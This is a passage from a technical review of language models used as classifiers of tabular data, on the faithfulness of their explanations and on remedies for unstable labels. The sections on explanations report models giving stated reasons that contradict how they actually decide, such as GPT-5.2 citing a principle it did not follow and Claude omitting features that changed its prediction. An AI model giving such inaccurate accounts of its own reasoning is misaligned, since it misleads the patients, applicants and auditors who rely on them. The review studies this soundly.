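This measure needs no true labels. A high value would mean that Opus's rule correctly described its mistakes, and a low value would mean that the rule was unfaithful as well as false. Garnelo and Czarnecki used the code only to draw the boundaries.

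The prompt may also have made a faithful answer impossible by asking for a compact expression in the two coordinates. With two columns, Opus labels points much as a nearest-neighbour method does, and such a method has no short formula because its boundary depends on where all 160 examples lie. A faithful explanation would be that each point got the label of the examples around it. A model that complies with the prompt has to give something simpler than what it did. This makes the result less surprising, but the same problem can arise in practice, since a doctor who asks for a cut-off is making the same kind of request.

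### Comparing stated effects with SHAP values

Nobody can draw the boundary for a table with 20 columns, so researchers need another way to find out which features move a model's predictions. A common one is SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the features. It starts from a few background rows that represent typical cases, swaps in the patient's values one feature at a time, and records how much the prediction moves at each step. Because a step can depend on which values are already in place, SHAP averages over the possible orders:

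$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_\pi(j) \cup \{j\}\big) - v\big(B_\pi(j)\big)\Big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the patient's values and the others have background values, and $B_\pi(j)$ is the set of features that come before feature $j$ in order $\pi$.

Suppose the probability of heart disease is 0.40 for the background rows, 0.50 with the patient's cholesterol swapped in, 0.55 with the patient's age swapped in, and 0.70 with both. Cholesterol adds 0.10 if it is swapped in before age and 0.15 if after, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.125. Age adds 0.15 if it is swapped in first and 0.20 if second, so its SHAP value is 0.175. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the patient's probability and the background probability.

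AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, computed SHAP values for four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Without any labelled examples, each model gave the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance worker's licence would lapse. SHAP swaps feature values between a row and background rows, and every swap requires another call to the model. To limit the number of calls, they used 250 rows per table, five background rows and only four orders for swapping the features, but still needed about 1.3 million calls.

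In separate prompts, they named one feature and asked whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. They then worked out the actual effect from the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values. A correlation above 0.1 counts as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral. These are the shares of features for which the stated effect was the actual one, averaged over the three tables:

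| Model | Effect only | Effect with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random guessing among three answers would be right 33 percent of the time. The tables have only 47 numeric features in total, so a guessing model could easily score from 20 to 47 percent, and only Gemma is clearly above that range. Even Gemma's lead is uncertain, because 33 percent is the wrong baseline if one effect is much more common than the others. If half of a model's actual effects were positive, it could reach 50 percent by always answering "positive". AlMarri and colleagues recommend reporting a measure that corrects for this.

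The models also disagreed with their SHAP values on many of the features that mattered most to their predictions. The effects a model states, like its labels, depend on how the user asks. Asking for a written reason raised every model's average agreement, which AlMarri and colleagues call a consistent improvement. On the loan table, for example, Mistral went from 3 right answers out of 12 to 7. But asking for a reason lowered agreement in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and table.

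Some of the mismatches may come from the wording of the question. In the bankruptcy task the positive class is going bankrupt, so a "positive" impact means the feature makes bankruptcy more likely. A model asked about a profit ratio could answer "positive" because profit is good for a company, or because the ratio is useful for the task. In the two examples that AlMarri and colleagues plot, the model answered "positive" and the SHAP values fell steeply as the feature rose. Such a misreading would produce this pattern, and asking whether a higher value makes bankruptcy more or less likely would rule out the misreading.

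A larger limitation is that the question gave the model a feature's name but no row of data, so the answer describes what the model generally expects of the feature, not why it would label a particular company a certain way. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the model draws its answers from the names themselves. If so, the test shows that a model's general statements about a feature are a poor guide to how it uses that feature, but its explanations might be more or less accurate if it saw the row.

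SHAP is also an imperfect measure. The values are rough because they come from only four orders and five background rows, and some of these models hardly responded to the data in a useful way (two had an AUC below 0.45 on the licence table). Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) warn in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that trivial changes in how a table encodes its features can alter such scores drastically, and that users tend to trust the scores too readily.

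### A sensible reason that does not describe the model

A companion study of loans gives a clearer example of an unfaithful reason. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters how a borrower's debt-to-income ratio affects repayment. All three answered that a higher ratio makes repayment less likely. This is sound finance, and LightGBM, a tree ensemble fitted to the loan records, followed the same pattern. But Gemma-2-9B's SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its predicted probability of repayment, contrary to its stated reasoning.

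The study's abstract reports that such statements often fail to match the SHAP values, but its analysis concludes that they often do match. The study examines only two features closely, debt-to-income ratio and credit grade, which are too few to support either conclusion. For credit grade, all three models' statements matched their behaviour. The models also wrote a reason for each loan, which is closer to what an applicant would receive, but the study gives no agreement rate for those reasons.

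In the same paper, a higher interest rate raised the chance of repayment predicted by LightGBM, a tree ensemble, but lowered the chance predicted by all three language models. The language models' direction looks more natural, because lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM also had the credit grade, which carries much of the same information as the interest rate. Once the grade has accounted for the risk, the interest rate's remaining effect can go the other way. A reason can therefore contradict LightGBM's SHAP values and still be true of borrowers.

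### Asking what would change the label

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the label, for example "with a cholesterol of 195, the answer would have been no". This is a claim about the model's own behaviour, so anyone can test it by sending the edited row in a new conversation, without true labels, SHAP values or judgement by eye.

Mayne and colleagues built three tables for this purpose. One is the income table on which they tried 50 wordings of the question. Another is for predicting house prices, and the third is for predicting heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, much like the running example. Each table contains every combination of the allowed values, which gives 1,936 rows for heart disease. Seven models labelled every row, so for any row the researchers could look up the nearest one that the same model labelled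 differently.

Distance here is the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\max_k - \min_k}$$

Cholesterol ranges from 150 to 300 in the heart table. Lowering it from 240 to 195 covers 0.30 of that range, and dividing by the number of features, which is four, gives a distance of 0.075. If lowering it to 225 would have changed the label, the smallest sufficient distance is 0.025, and the suggested edit has an *excess distance* of 0.05.

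The models received two kinds of request. One asked for any revision of the row that would have changed the answer, and the other for the smallest such revision, with the distance formula spelled out. These are averages over the seven models:

| Table | Request | Edits that changed the label | Excess distance | Edits that were the smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
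| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.09% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Nearly every edit worked when the models could change as much as they liked, but the edits were so large that they revealed little. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, 46 percent of the time it chose the largest house in the table, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Similarly, a heart patient might be told that the label would have been "no" for a healthy 30-year-old. This is true of almost any model and doesn't tell the patient whether cholesterol affected the label.

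When the models had to find the smallest change, most of their claims were false. In the heart table, 73 percent of the edited patients kept the label the model had implied they would lose. The small excess distances in these rows are less impressive than they look, because they cover only the edits that worked. A tiny edit works when the patient is already close to the switching point, and then it can hardly overshoot by much.

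Mayne and colleagues found that neither unstable labels nor, at least for the stronger models, poor arithmetic explained the failed edits. Rewording the income question fixed few of them. When asked which of four houses was closest to a fifth by the distance formula, Llama 3.3 70B was right 72 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 70B 99.8 percent of the time, and o3 every time. Yet o3's smallest edits succeeded on only 32 to 50 percent of rows.

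The more likely cause is that the models don't work out how they would label the edited row. Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to do so in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, the text it writes before answering. In the traces, DeepSeek-R1 treated the decision boundary as belonging to another model that it couldn't inspect. Instructions to imagine seeing each edited row afresh and predict the answer raised the success rate on house prices only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in another conversation.

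The editing task is demanding because a model might correctly report that cholesterol weighs heavily in its labels and still be unable to identify whether its answer changes at 225 or at 210. The failed edits show that these models can't locate the switching point, but the models may still be able to name the features that matter.

### Whether a reason helps to predict other labels

A more recent experiment by an overlapping team required less precision and had more favourable results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a faithful reason should help an observer predict how the model will label similar cases. If a model labels a patient "yes" and gives age as the reason, an observer should expect "no" for a younger patient who is otherwise the same.

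The observers in their experiment are five other language models, the predictors. A predictor sees a row, the label that the model under test gave it, and a second row that differs in one or two features. It guesses how the model under test will label the second row, once without the model's explanation and once with it. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct guesses, the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* is

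$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

The gain is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove. For Qwen3-32B, the predictors were right 71.2 percent of the time without explanations and 81.4 percent with them. The explanations removed 10.3 of 28.8 points of error, a gain of 36 percent. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the guesses worse.

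The experiment tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Six of the seven datasets are tables on topics such as heart disease, diabetes and income, and the seventh consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every model had a positive average gain across the datasets, ranging from 11 percent for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B.

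A model's explanations can be faithful to its labels even when the labels are often wrong. Gemma 3 4B's explanations had the highest gain of all, and they describe fairly well how it labels people. But its labels had little to do with people's actual outcomes and were right only 52.6 percent of the time on the six tables.

### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

Any plausible reason might help a predictor, whether or not it describes the model under test. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same label:

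| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanation was more useful than another model's in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. The advantage is too consistent to be chance, but it is small, since explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining gave roughly nine tenths of the gain. Most of what the explanations convey must be ideas that different models share about what matters in heart disease or income.

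Part of the gain also comes from reducing how often the predictors expect a label to change when it stays the same. They made this error in 17 to 39 percent of such cases without an explanation and in 12 to 20 percent with one. A text that supports the first label will tend to reduce this error even if it reveals nothing about how the model decides. Comparing the results with a predictor that always repeats the first label would show how much this matters.

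Explanations helped the better predictors less. They removed about a third of the errors for the three weaker predictors and about a quarter for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash without an explanation was right as often as Gemma 3 27B with one (79 percent). The published gains may therefore overstate how much explanations would help the strongest models of late 2026.

Raising the reasoning effort increased the gain slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.2. For the Qwen models, the full reasoning traces were less useful to the predictors than the short explanations written for users, perhaps because the traces were about five times as long.

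### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 percent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 8 percent for GPT-5.2 and 15 percent for Qwen3-0.6B. The definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to guess. It also leaves out explanations that misled only some of the predictors.

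In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it had the car swerve into the men. In an income example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation left out race and marital status, but its prediction changed when those two features did.

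In the income table as a whole, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same, so such omissions may not be a sign that the models hide social bias. Misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

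Random variation in the labels explains only a minority of the failures. A predictor that always chose the most likely label would have achieved a gain of 78 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual gains were 36 and 35 percent.

### Reconciling the results

The 36 percent gain and the 73 percent failure rate can both hold because the two experiments used different tasks. In the gain experiment, Mayne and colleagues sorted every numeric feature into ranges before any model saw it. A heart patient, for example, is described as "between 40 and 50 years old" with "normal cholesterol". A model can't misreport 245 as 290 if the prompt contains neither number, and it can't cite the wrong cut-off if the people who prepared the data have already chosen the cut-offs.

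Suppose a model labels a patient "yes" and gives high cholesterol as the reason. A predictor given the same patient with normal cholesterol will guess "no" and may well be right. The counterfactual experiment would test whether the same model can identify if its answer changes at 225 or at 210, and "high cholesterol" doesn't specify a threshold. A model can roughly identify which features matter, and in which direction, without being able to locate the boundary.

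Model size does not explain the difference well. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain and is smaller than three of the four models whose stated effects AlMarri and colleagues compared with SHAP values. However, it is newer than those models, and it was given the whole row when it generated its explanation. Repeating the gain experiment with exact measurements, and with pairs of patients on either side of the point where the model's prediction changes, would show how much the favourable result depends on the ranges.

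The gain is also an average, and it varied widely. It was 43 percent on the diabetes table and 6 percent on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictors considerably worse (−30 percent). Even after reading Qwen3-32B's explanations, the predictors were wrong about 19 of every 100 second rows. An auditor could learn something about how a bank's model generally treats applicants from several hundred of its explanations, but an applicant who has been refused a loan gets only one.

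A model's stated confidence is a weak guide to which explanations to trust. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 17 points when it rated its confidence as high, 9 points when medium and 3 when low. Explanations from the other GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models also helped more at high confidence than at medium, but the small open models showed no steady pattern. Across all 18 models, labels given with high confidence were correct less often (57 percent) than the few given with low confidence (68 percent).

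## Making labels more stable through averaging, calibration and training

A hospital that wants a patient's label to stay the same, whatever the order of the columns in its spreadsheet, can change how it uses the language model or train the model further. The remedies differ in what they need and in what they leave unrepaired:

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | What it cannot fix |
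|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over prompts | One row in several orders or wordings | One averaged score | One model run per prompt | Errors that all the prompts share |
| Empty-prompt calibration | Scores for the row and for a prompt without a row | Shifted scores | One extra run per prompt | A poor ranking of the rows |
| Choosing a threshold | Scores for labelled rows | A cut-off | Labelled rows | A poor ranking of the rows |
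| Constrained output | The permitted labels | Always a permitted label | Very little | Wrong labels |
| Automated prompt search | Labelled rows and many candidate prompts | The prompt that scored best | Many runs | The model's sensitivity to the prompt |
| Training on varied prompts | Labelled rows in several versions | New weights | Labels and computing time | Kinds of change absent from training |
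| Randomized smoothing | Noisy copies of a row | A label and the size of change it withstands | Training and hundreds of runs per row | Larger changes, and changes to the wording |

All of them can make a label more stable without making it right.

### Averaging over several prompts

The hospital can send the model the same patient's data $K$ times, with the features in a different order each time, and average the $K$ scores for heart disease. If it gets only labels, it can use the most common one.

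How much this helps depends on how similar the errors are under different orders. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, across patients, of the gap between the model's score and the patient's true probability of disease. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between these errors under two different orders. The variance of the averaged error is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

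With $\sigma = 0.12$, $\rho = 0.3$ and $K = 10$, the variance is 0.0144 × 0.37 = 0.0053, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.07. Independent errors would give 0.04. Averaging more orders cannot bring the standard deviation below $0.12\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.066, so going from 10 orders to 100 takes ten times as much computation and barely reduces it.

Averaging improves stability more than accuracy. In this example, the error that all orders share has a standard deviation of 0.066, and the error that varies with the order has one of 0.100. Averaging ten orders reduces the second figure to 0.032 but does not change the first. The score then varies about a third as much between sets of ten orders as it did between single orders, while the total error falls by about 40 percent.

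The formula also leaves out any bias that is the same for every patient. Suppose a feature name leads the model to add 0.08 to every score, whatever the order. A patient whose true probability is 0.45 then gets an average of about 0.53, and averaging more scores makes the patient more likely to end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Qwen3.8-27B also mislabeled 17 percent of the rows under all six of Zhang and colleagues' rewrites, and a vote would not correct those errors.

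The numbers in the example are invented. Pecher and colleagues list averaging over prompts among the usual remedies but did not test it. A hospital can measure the part of the error that changes with the order by comparing each of its patients' scores across orders, even if it doesn't know their outcomes. It does need the outcomes to measure the part of the error that all orders share.

Averaging takes more runs when the model predicts a quantity, because one run gives the probability of every label but only one sampled number. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small networks to estimate the mean, median and spread of Llama-2-7B's forecasts from its internal state after a single run. On time series with values between −1 and 1, the networks' estimates of the mean had a mean squared error of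 0.006, compared with 0.035 for using the average of the series. The networks could replace the 100 samples otherwise drawn for each prompt. But they estimate the spread of answers to only one prompt, so averaging over ten orderings of the prompt would still need ten runs.

### Dividing out the answer to an empty prompt

*Calibration* can mean adjusting a model's scores to remove a known bias. Zhao and colleagues, who described recency bias in GPT-3, proposed measuring the bias with a prompt that contains no case to label. If the model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, the preference must come from the wording, the label names or the examples. The correction divides it out:

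$$\tilde{p}_c = \frac{p_c \,/\, p_c^{\text{empty}}}{\sum_k p_k \,/\, p_k^{\text{empty}}}$$

Suppose the heart patient's row gives 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". Dividing these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.86 and 1.33, which become 0.39 and 0.61 when rescaled to add up to 1, so the label changes from "yes" to "no". The measurements had lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.6, so the correction treats them as evidence against disease. With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7.

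The correction can also cancel some effects of wording. In an earlier example, a new wording added 0.41 to every patient's log-odds. If the new wording adds the same amount to the empty prompt's log-odds, the division removes this effect completely. The hospital needs a new empty prompt for every wording, order and set of examples, but can use each one for all its patients.

The method assumes that the model's preference for a label when the prompt contains no patient data is a mistake. If that preference reflects how common heart disease is among the hospital's patients, dividing it out discards real information. The correction also leaves the ranking of patients unchanged and can't cancel an effect that differs from patient to patient. An empty prompt for a table could leave a blank after "Cholesterol:", use "cholesterol: unknown" or omit the feature names. Each version may produce a different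 preference, and it isn't clear which one to use.

### A comparison on text

Pecher and colleagues compared calibration with several other remedies on their text-classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tried different neutral prompts for calibration and kept the empty one, which did best on average.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Two labelled examples per class | The most consistent gain in accuracy and the most consistent drop in variation between wordings |
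| Empty-prompt calibration | Slightly smaller and less consistent gains |
| Both together | Little further gain |
| Instruction-tuned version of the model | About 1 to 15 percent more accuracy with minimal prompts, 6 to 21 percent with instruction prompts |
| Padding the prompt with "unknown word" tokens | Often lower accuracy, sometimes below random guessing |
| Chat formatting | Helps when the model generates a reply, hurts with label scoring |

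With Llama-3.1-8B, calibration ranged from 1.5 points better than labelled examples on film reviews to 8 points worse on news topics. Because combining the two gave only a small gain, Pecher and colleagues infer that they address the same problem. This is plausible, since both help when the prompt doesn't make clear which words can be labels.

Labelled examples also bring back the effects of which examples the user picks and in what order. Pecher and colleagues measured variation across ten wordings but not across different sets of examples, so their measurement leaves out this source of instability.

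### Restricting the reply to permitted labels

Some label flips come from the parser, as when Llama-3.3-70B wrote "Yes." and the software accepted only "yes". Constrained output prevents these flips. Before each token is chosen, the software sets the probability of any token that would break a fixed format to zero, so the finished reply always fits the format.

*From Flows to Words* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used this method to label network traffic. The format limits each reply to a single record with two fields, a prediction of "attack" or "benign" and a probability of attack between 0 and 1. This makes every reply readable, but the two fields can still contradict each other. For example, a prediction of "benign" with a 0.9 probability of attack would be valid.

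The constraint can also hide a failure, because the software still outputs one of the two labels even when the model gives almost no probability to either. Label scoring has the same problem after a vague prompt.

### The UNSW-NB15 intrusion study

Rehman and colleagues tested how far prompting alone could go on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network flows with 39 numeric features and 3 categorical ones. They wrote each flow as a short text with rounded values. At the top they put several flags, which a program computed from the raw numbers. One flag marks a lopsided exchange:

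$$\frac{\text{bytes sent} + 1}{\text{bytes received} + 1} > \tau_{\text{bytes}} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\text{packets sent} + 1}{\text{packets received} + 1} > \tau_{\text{packets}}$$

A flow with 9,999 bytes sent and 99 received has a ratio of 100. Other flags mark high packet rates, short bursts, odd connection timing, rare services, and unusual values of a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. Rehman and colleagues set the cut-offs from summary statistics and analysts' rules of thumb. With these flags, the model doesn't have to do the division and comparison itself, which it does poorly.

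| Model and prompt | Flows | Accuracy | F1 for attacks | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no guidance | – | 0.090 | – | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no guidance | – | 0.455 | – | 0.313 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, instructions | – | 0.455 | – | 0.313 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions and flags | 200 | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 3B, examples, flags, chosen threshold | 1,000 | 0.696 | 0.682 | – |
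| Qwen2.5-7B, flags | 2,000 | 0.504 | 0.433 | 0.496 |
| Qwen, chosen threshold | 1,700 | 0.559 | 0.694 | 0.453 |

The scores in the first three rows are what a model would get by giving every flow the same label. If that label is right for a share $a$ of the flows, its F1 is $2a/(1+a)$ and the other label's F1 is zero, so the macro-averaged F1 is $a/(1+a)$. For accuracies of 0.090 and 0.455, this gives 0.083 and 0.313, which match the table. TinyLlama gave every flow the same label even when its instructions explained what to look for. Such labels would stay the same under any rewording of the prompt that didn't change this behavior.

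The best result, a macro-averaged F1 of 0.78, came from using instructions and flags together. Their separate contributions are unclear because the runs also used different models. The closest comparison is between the two 3-billion-parameter Qwen runs, where accuracy rose from 0.455 to 0.696, but the second run added examples, flags and a new threshold at the same time. XGBoost, fitted to the full training set, reached 0.953.

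To choose the threshold, Rehman and colleagues tried different cut-offs on a small labelled set and kept the one with the highest F1 for attacks:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\; F_1\big(\mathbf{1}[\hat{p}_i \geq \tau]\big)$$

Maximising F1 on 300 labelled flows gave a threshold of about 0.15. On 1,700 other flows, the model then caught all 849 attacks but also flagged 750 of the 851 benign flows. Its F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.69, only slightly above the 0.67 from calling every flow an attack. Because the model's scores separated attacks from benign flows so poorly, maximising F1 set a threshold that labelled nearly every flow an attack.

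Rehman and colleagues read the falling scores on larger samples as a limit of prompting, but the model, prompt, threshold and mix of flows all varied between runs. Sample size itself can't be the cause, because the model labels each flow independently of the others. The drop is also too large to be chance, since the margin of error on 200 flows is only about 6 points. Rehman and colleagues describe the samples as balanced, but the scores for the 2,000 flows fit a sample with about 55 percent attacks, where always answering "attack" would have been more accurate than the model. The run with the new threshold had equal shares of both classes, so it probably used different flows and doesn't isolate the threshold's effect.

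### Automated prompt search

Software can also search for better prompts. Sanatizadeh and colleagues tried this on their GPT-4o system with DSPy, a toolkit that generates candidate prompts and keeps those that score best on labelled rows. The system performed only marginally better than with their handwritten prompts, and they conclude that better prompts alone are unlikely to close the gap with conventional methods.

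They also found that the system's predictions were mostly stable across repeated runs and temperatures, except on harder tables. They attribute the remaining instability more to the prompt than to random sampling. A prompt search does not remove this instability, because it selects the wording with the best average score. The model may be just as sensitive to small changes in the new wording as to changes in the old one. A hospital would get consistent labels by fixing any prompt, not just the one the search chose.

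### Training on shuffled columns

*TabXLLM* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce those with higher rewards. For every training row, the model wrote five answers under each of four column orders. The reward was 1 for a correct label, 0.1 for a wrong but properly formatted label, and 0 for anything else.

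The usual method compares each answer with others to the same prompt. If all five are right or all five are wrong, there is nothing to learn from. Cai and colleagues also compare each answer with all 20 answers across the four orders. The training signal for answer $i$ under order $k$ is

$$A_{k,i} = 0.1 \times \frac{R_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} + 0.9 \times \frac{R_{k,i} - \mu_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_{\text{all}}}$$

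where $R$ is the reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards under one order or under all four.

Suppose the model labels a patient correctly in all five answers under one column order and wrongly in all 15 answers under the other three. Within each order the rewards are identical, so the first term is zero. Across all 20 answers, the mean reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is 0.39. The correct answers get a signal of about +1.56 and the wrong ones about −0.52, so the model can learn from its sensitivity to column order.

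Cai and colleagues then tested the model on 53 classification tables that they had kept out of training:

| Model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| TabXLLM | 0.702 | 0.754 |
| Best of seven general language models | 0.593 | 0.611 |
| CatBoost, a tree ensemble | – | 0.740 |
| TabPFN | – | 0.697 |

Much of the gain comes from comparing answers across column orders. When the model wrote 20 answers instead of five under a single order, accuracy rose by only 0.006. Shuffling the columns at random, without comparing answers across orders, left accuracy 0.078 below that of the full method.

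These results show that the training makes the model more accurate, but Cai and colleagues don't report a flip rate, so it's unclear how much the labels still depend on column order. Training Clef and Kev-27B to choose among fixed answers did little to reduce the effect of column order.

A model can also score high accuracy by giving every row the same label, if most rows have that label. On a table of Taiwanese companies that was part of its training, TabXLLM labelled 96.77 percent of the test rows correctly, and the general-purpose Qwen3-8B labelled 3.23 percent correctly. The two figures add up to exactly 100, as they would if TabXLLM had called every company solvent, missing every bankruptcy, and Qwen3-8B had called every company bankrupt.

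### Training on several wordings

The same idea works for wording. Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025), in *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, studied a related task in which the model names a column's type from its values, such as "Location" for a list of cities. They fine-tuned some models on one prompt template and others on three, which differed in wording and in the order of the instruction, the values and the permitted labels. They tested each model on two templates not used in its training, one plain and one deliberately chatty.

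These are the weighted F1 scores, which count each type in proportion to its frequency, for models trained on small samples of VizNet, a collection of web tables:

| Model and share of training data | Templates in training | Familiar template | New, plain | New, chatty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 Base, 0.5% | 1 | 0.470 | 0.410 | 0.200 |
| FLAN-T5 Base, 0.5% | 3 | 0.519 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, 2% | 1 | 0.712 | 0.657 | 0.591 |
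| FLAN-T5 XXL, 2% | 3 | 0.747 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

Training on three templates nearly removed the gap between wordings and raised every score. But it also used three times as many prompts, and each template had its own way of sampling values from the column, so the gain is not due to wording alone.

Meng and colleagues ran a stricter test on SOTAB, another set of web tables, comparing training with three templates on a third of the columns to training with one template on all of them. For the largest FLAN model, using three templates only reduced the gap between wordings from almost 4 points to 2.3. The effect was much larger when they updated all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. After training with one template, its score fell by an average of 58 points on new wordings. With three, its score recovered fully on the plain wording and rose by 33 points on the chatty one, which probably still left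 the chatty wording more than 20 points behind. A model can evidently learn to ignore the kinds of variation it was trained on and still do poorly on an unfamiliar one. The scores are also averages, so they may hide label flips that cancel out.

### A guarantee against small changes in traffic

The remedies so far reduce instability but give no guarantee for a particular row. *Randomized smoothing* gives a narrow one. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies it against attackers who alter traffic to avoid detection.

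The attacker can set some features directly, such as the destination port, the sizes of outgoing packets and certain control flags. Others, such as the number of bytes the server sends back, are out of reach. Li adds random noise to the controllable features only, has a fine-tuned language model label each noisy copy, and takes the most common label. If the model gives that label with probability $p > 1/2$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then no change to the controllable features with a total length up to

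$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority label. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over the features, on a normalised scale.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so Li estimates a cautious lower bound from 200 runs, after 20 runs to pick the label. If all 200 runs agree, the bound at 99.9 percent confidence is 0.966. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the guaranteed radius is then 0.25 × 1.826, or 0.456. An attacker who shifts each of 14 features by 0.05 makes a change of length $0.05\sqrt{14} = 0.19$, well inside it. The table gives the share of flows that received the correct label and a guarantee against any such shift of up to 0.05 per feature:

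| Dataset | Controllable features | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 3.0% | 3.6% |

The method depends on training with noise. On the first two datasets, models fine-tuned only on clean data gave 14 to 57 percent of flows a correct label with a guarantee of at least 0.05. Models also fine-tuned on noisy copies did so for 68 to 100 percent of flows. The poor results on RT-IoT2022 improved greatly when Li doubled the number of noisy copies in training.

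The guarantee excludes some obvious attacks. Li codes a control flag as 0 or 1, so switching one on is a change of length 1, more than twice the largest radius possible with this amount of noise. The guarantee also covers only changes to the numbers, not new feature names, a different column order or a reworded question. A hospital could use the same method to protect a label against small measurement errors, but it would need 220 model runs per patient.

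The guarantee also does not make the label correct. On CIC-IDS-2018, the smoothed Llama model's most likely label was wrong for 18 percent of flows, but only 8 percent of all flows were left uncertified. At least 10 percent of flows therefore had a wrong label that was mathematically guaranteed to stay the same under small changes.

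## Tying labels and reasons to computed evidence

The methods so far all rely on the language model to turn the measurements into a label. Ordinary software can instead do some or all of that arithmetic. In the mildest version, the language model still chooses the label but works from rules or computed statistics. In stronger versions, a numeric method picks the label, and the language model contributes only its knowledge of the subject or only the written explanation. The label then depends less on the prompt, but the language model can still explain the classifier poorly, even when the classifier itself is good.

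### Rules in the prompt

A doctor could state in the prompt that heart disease is likely if cholesterol is above 240 and the maximum heart rate is below 150. The model no longer has to find the cut-offs, though it still has to compare the patient's numbers with them.

Grushina and colleagues tested this on their invented tables where, as noted earlier, the rules did little without a task description. The table below gives the AUCs for prompts that had a description, with and without 16 labelled examples:

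| Model | Description only | With 16 examples | With rules | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.581 | 0.644 | 0.732 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.667 | 0.772 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.762 | 0.862 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.734 | 0.795 | 0.779 | 0.818 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.661 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.771 |

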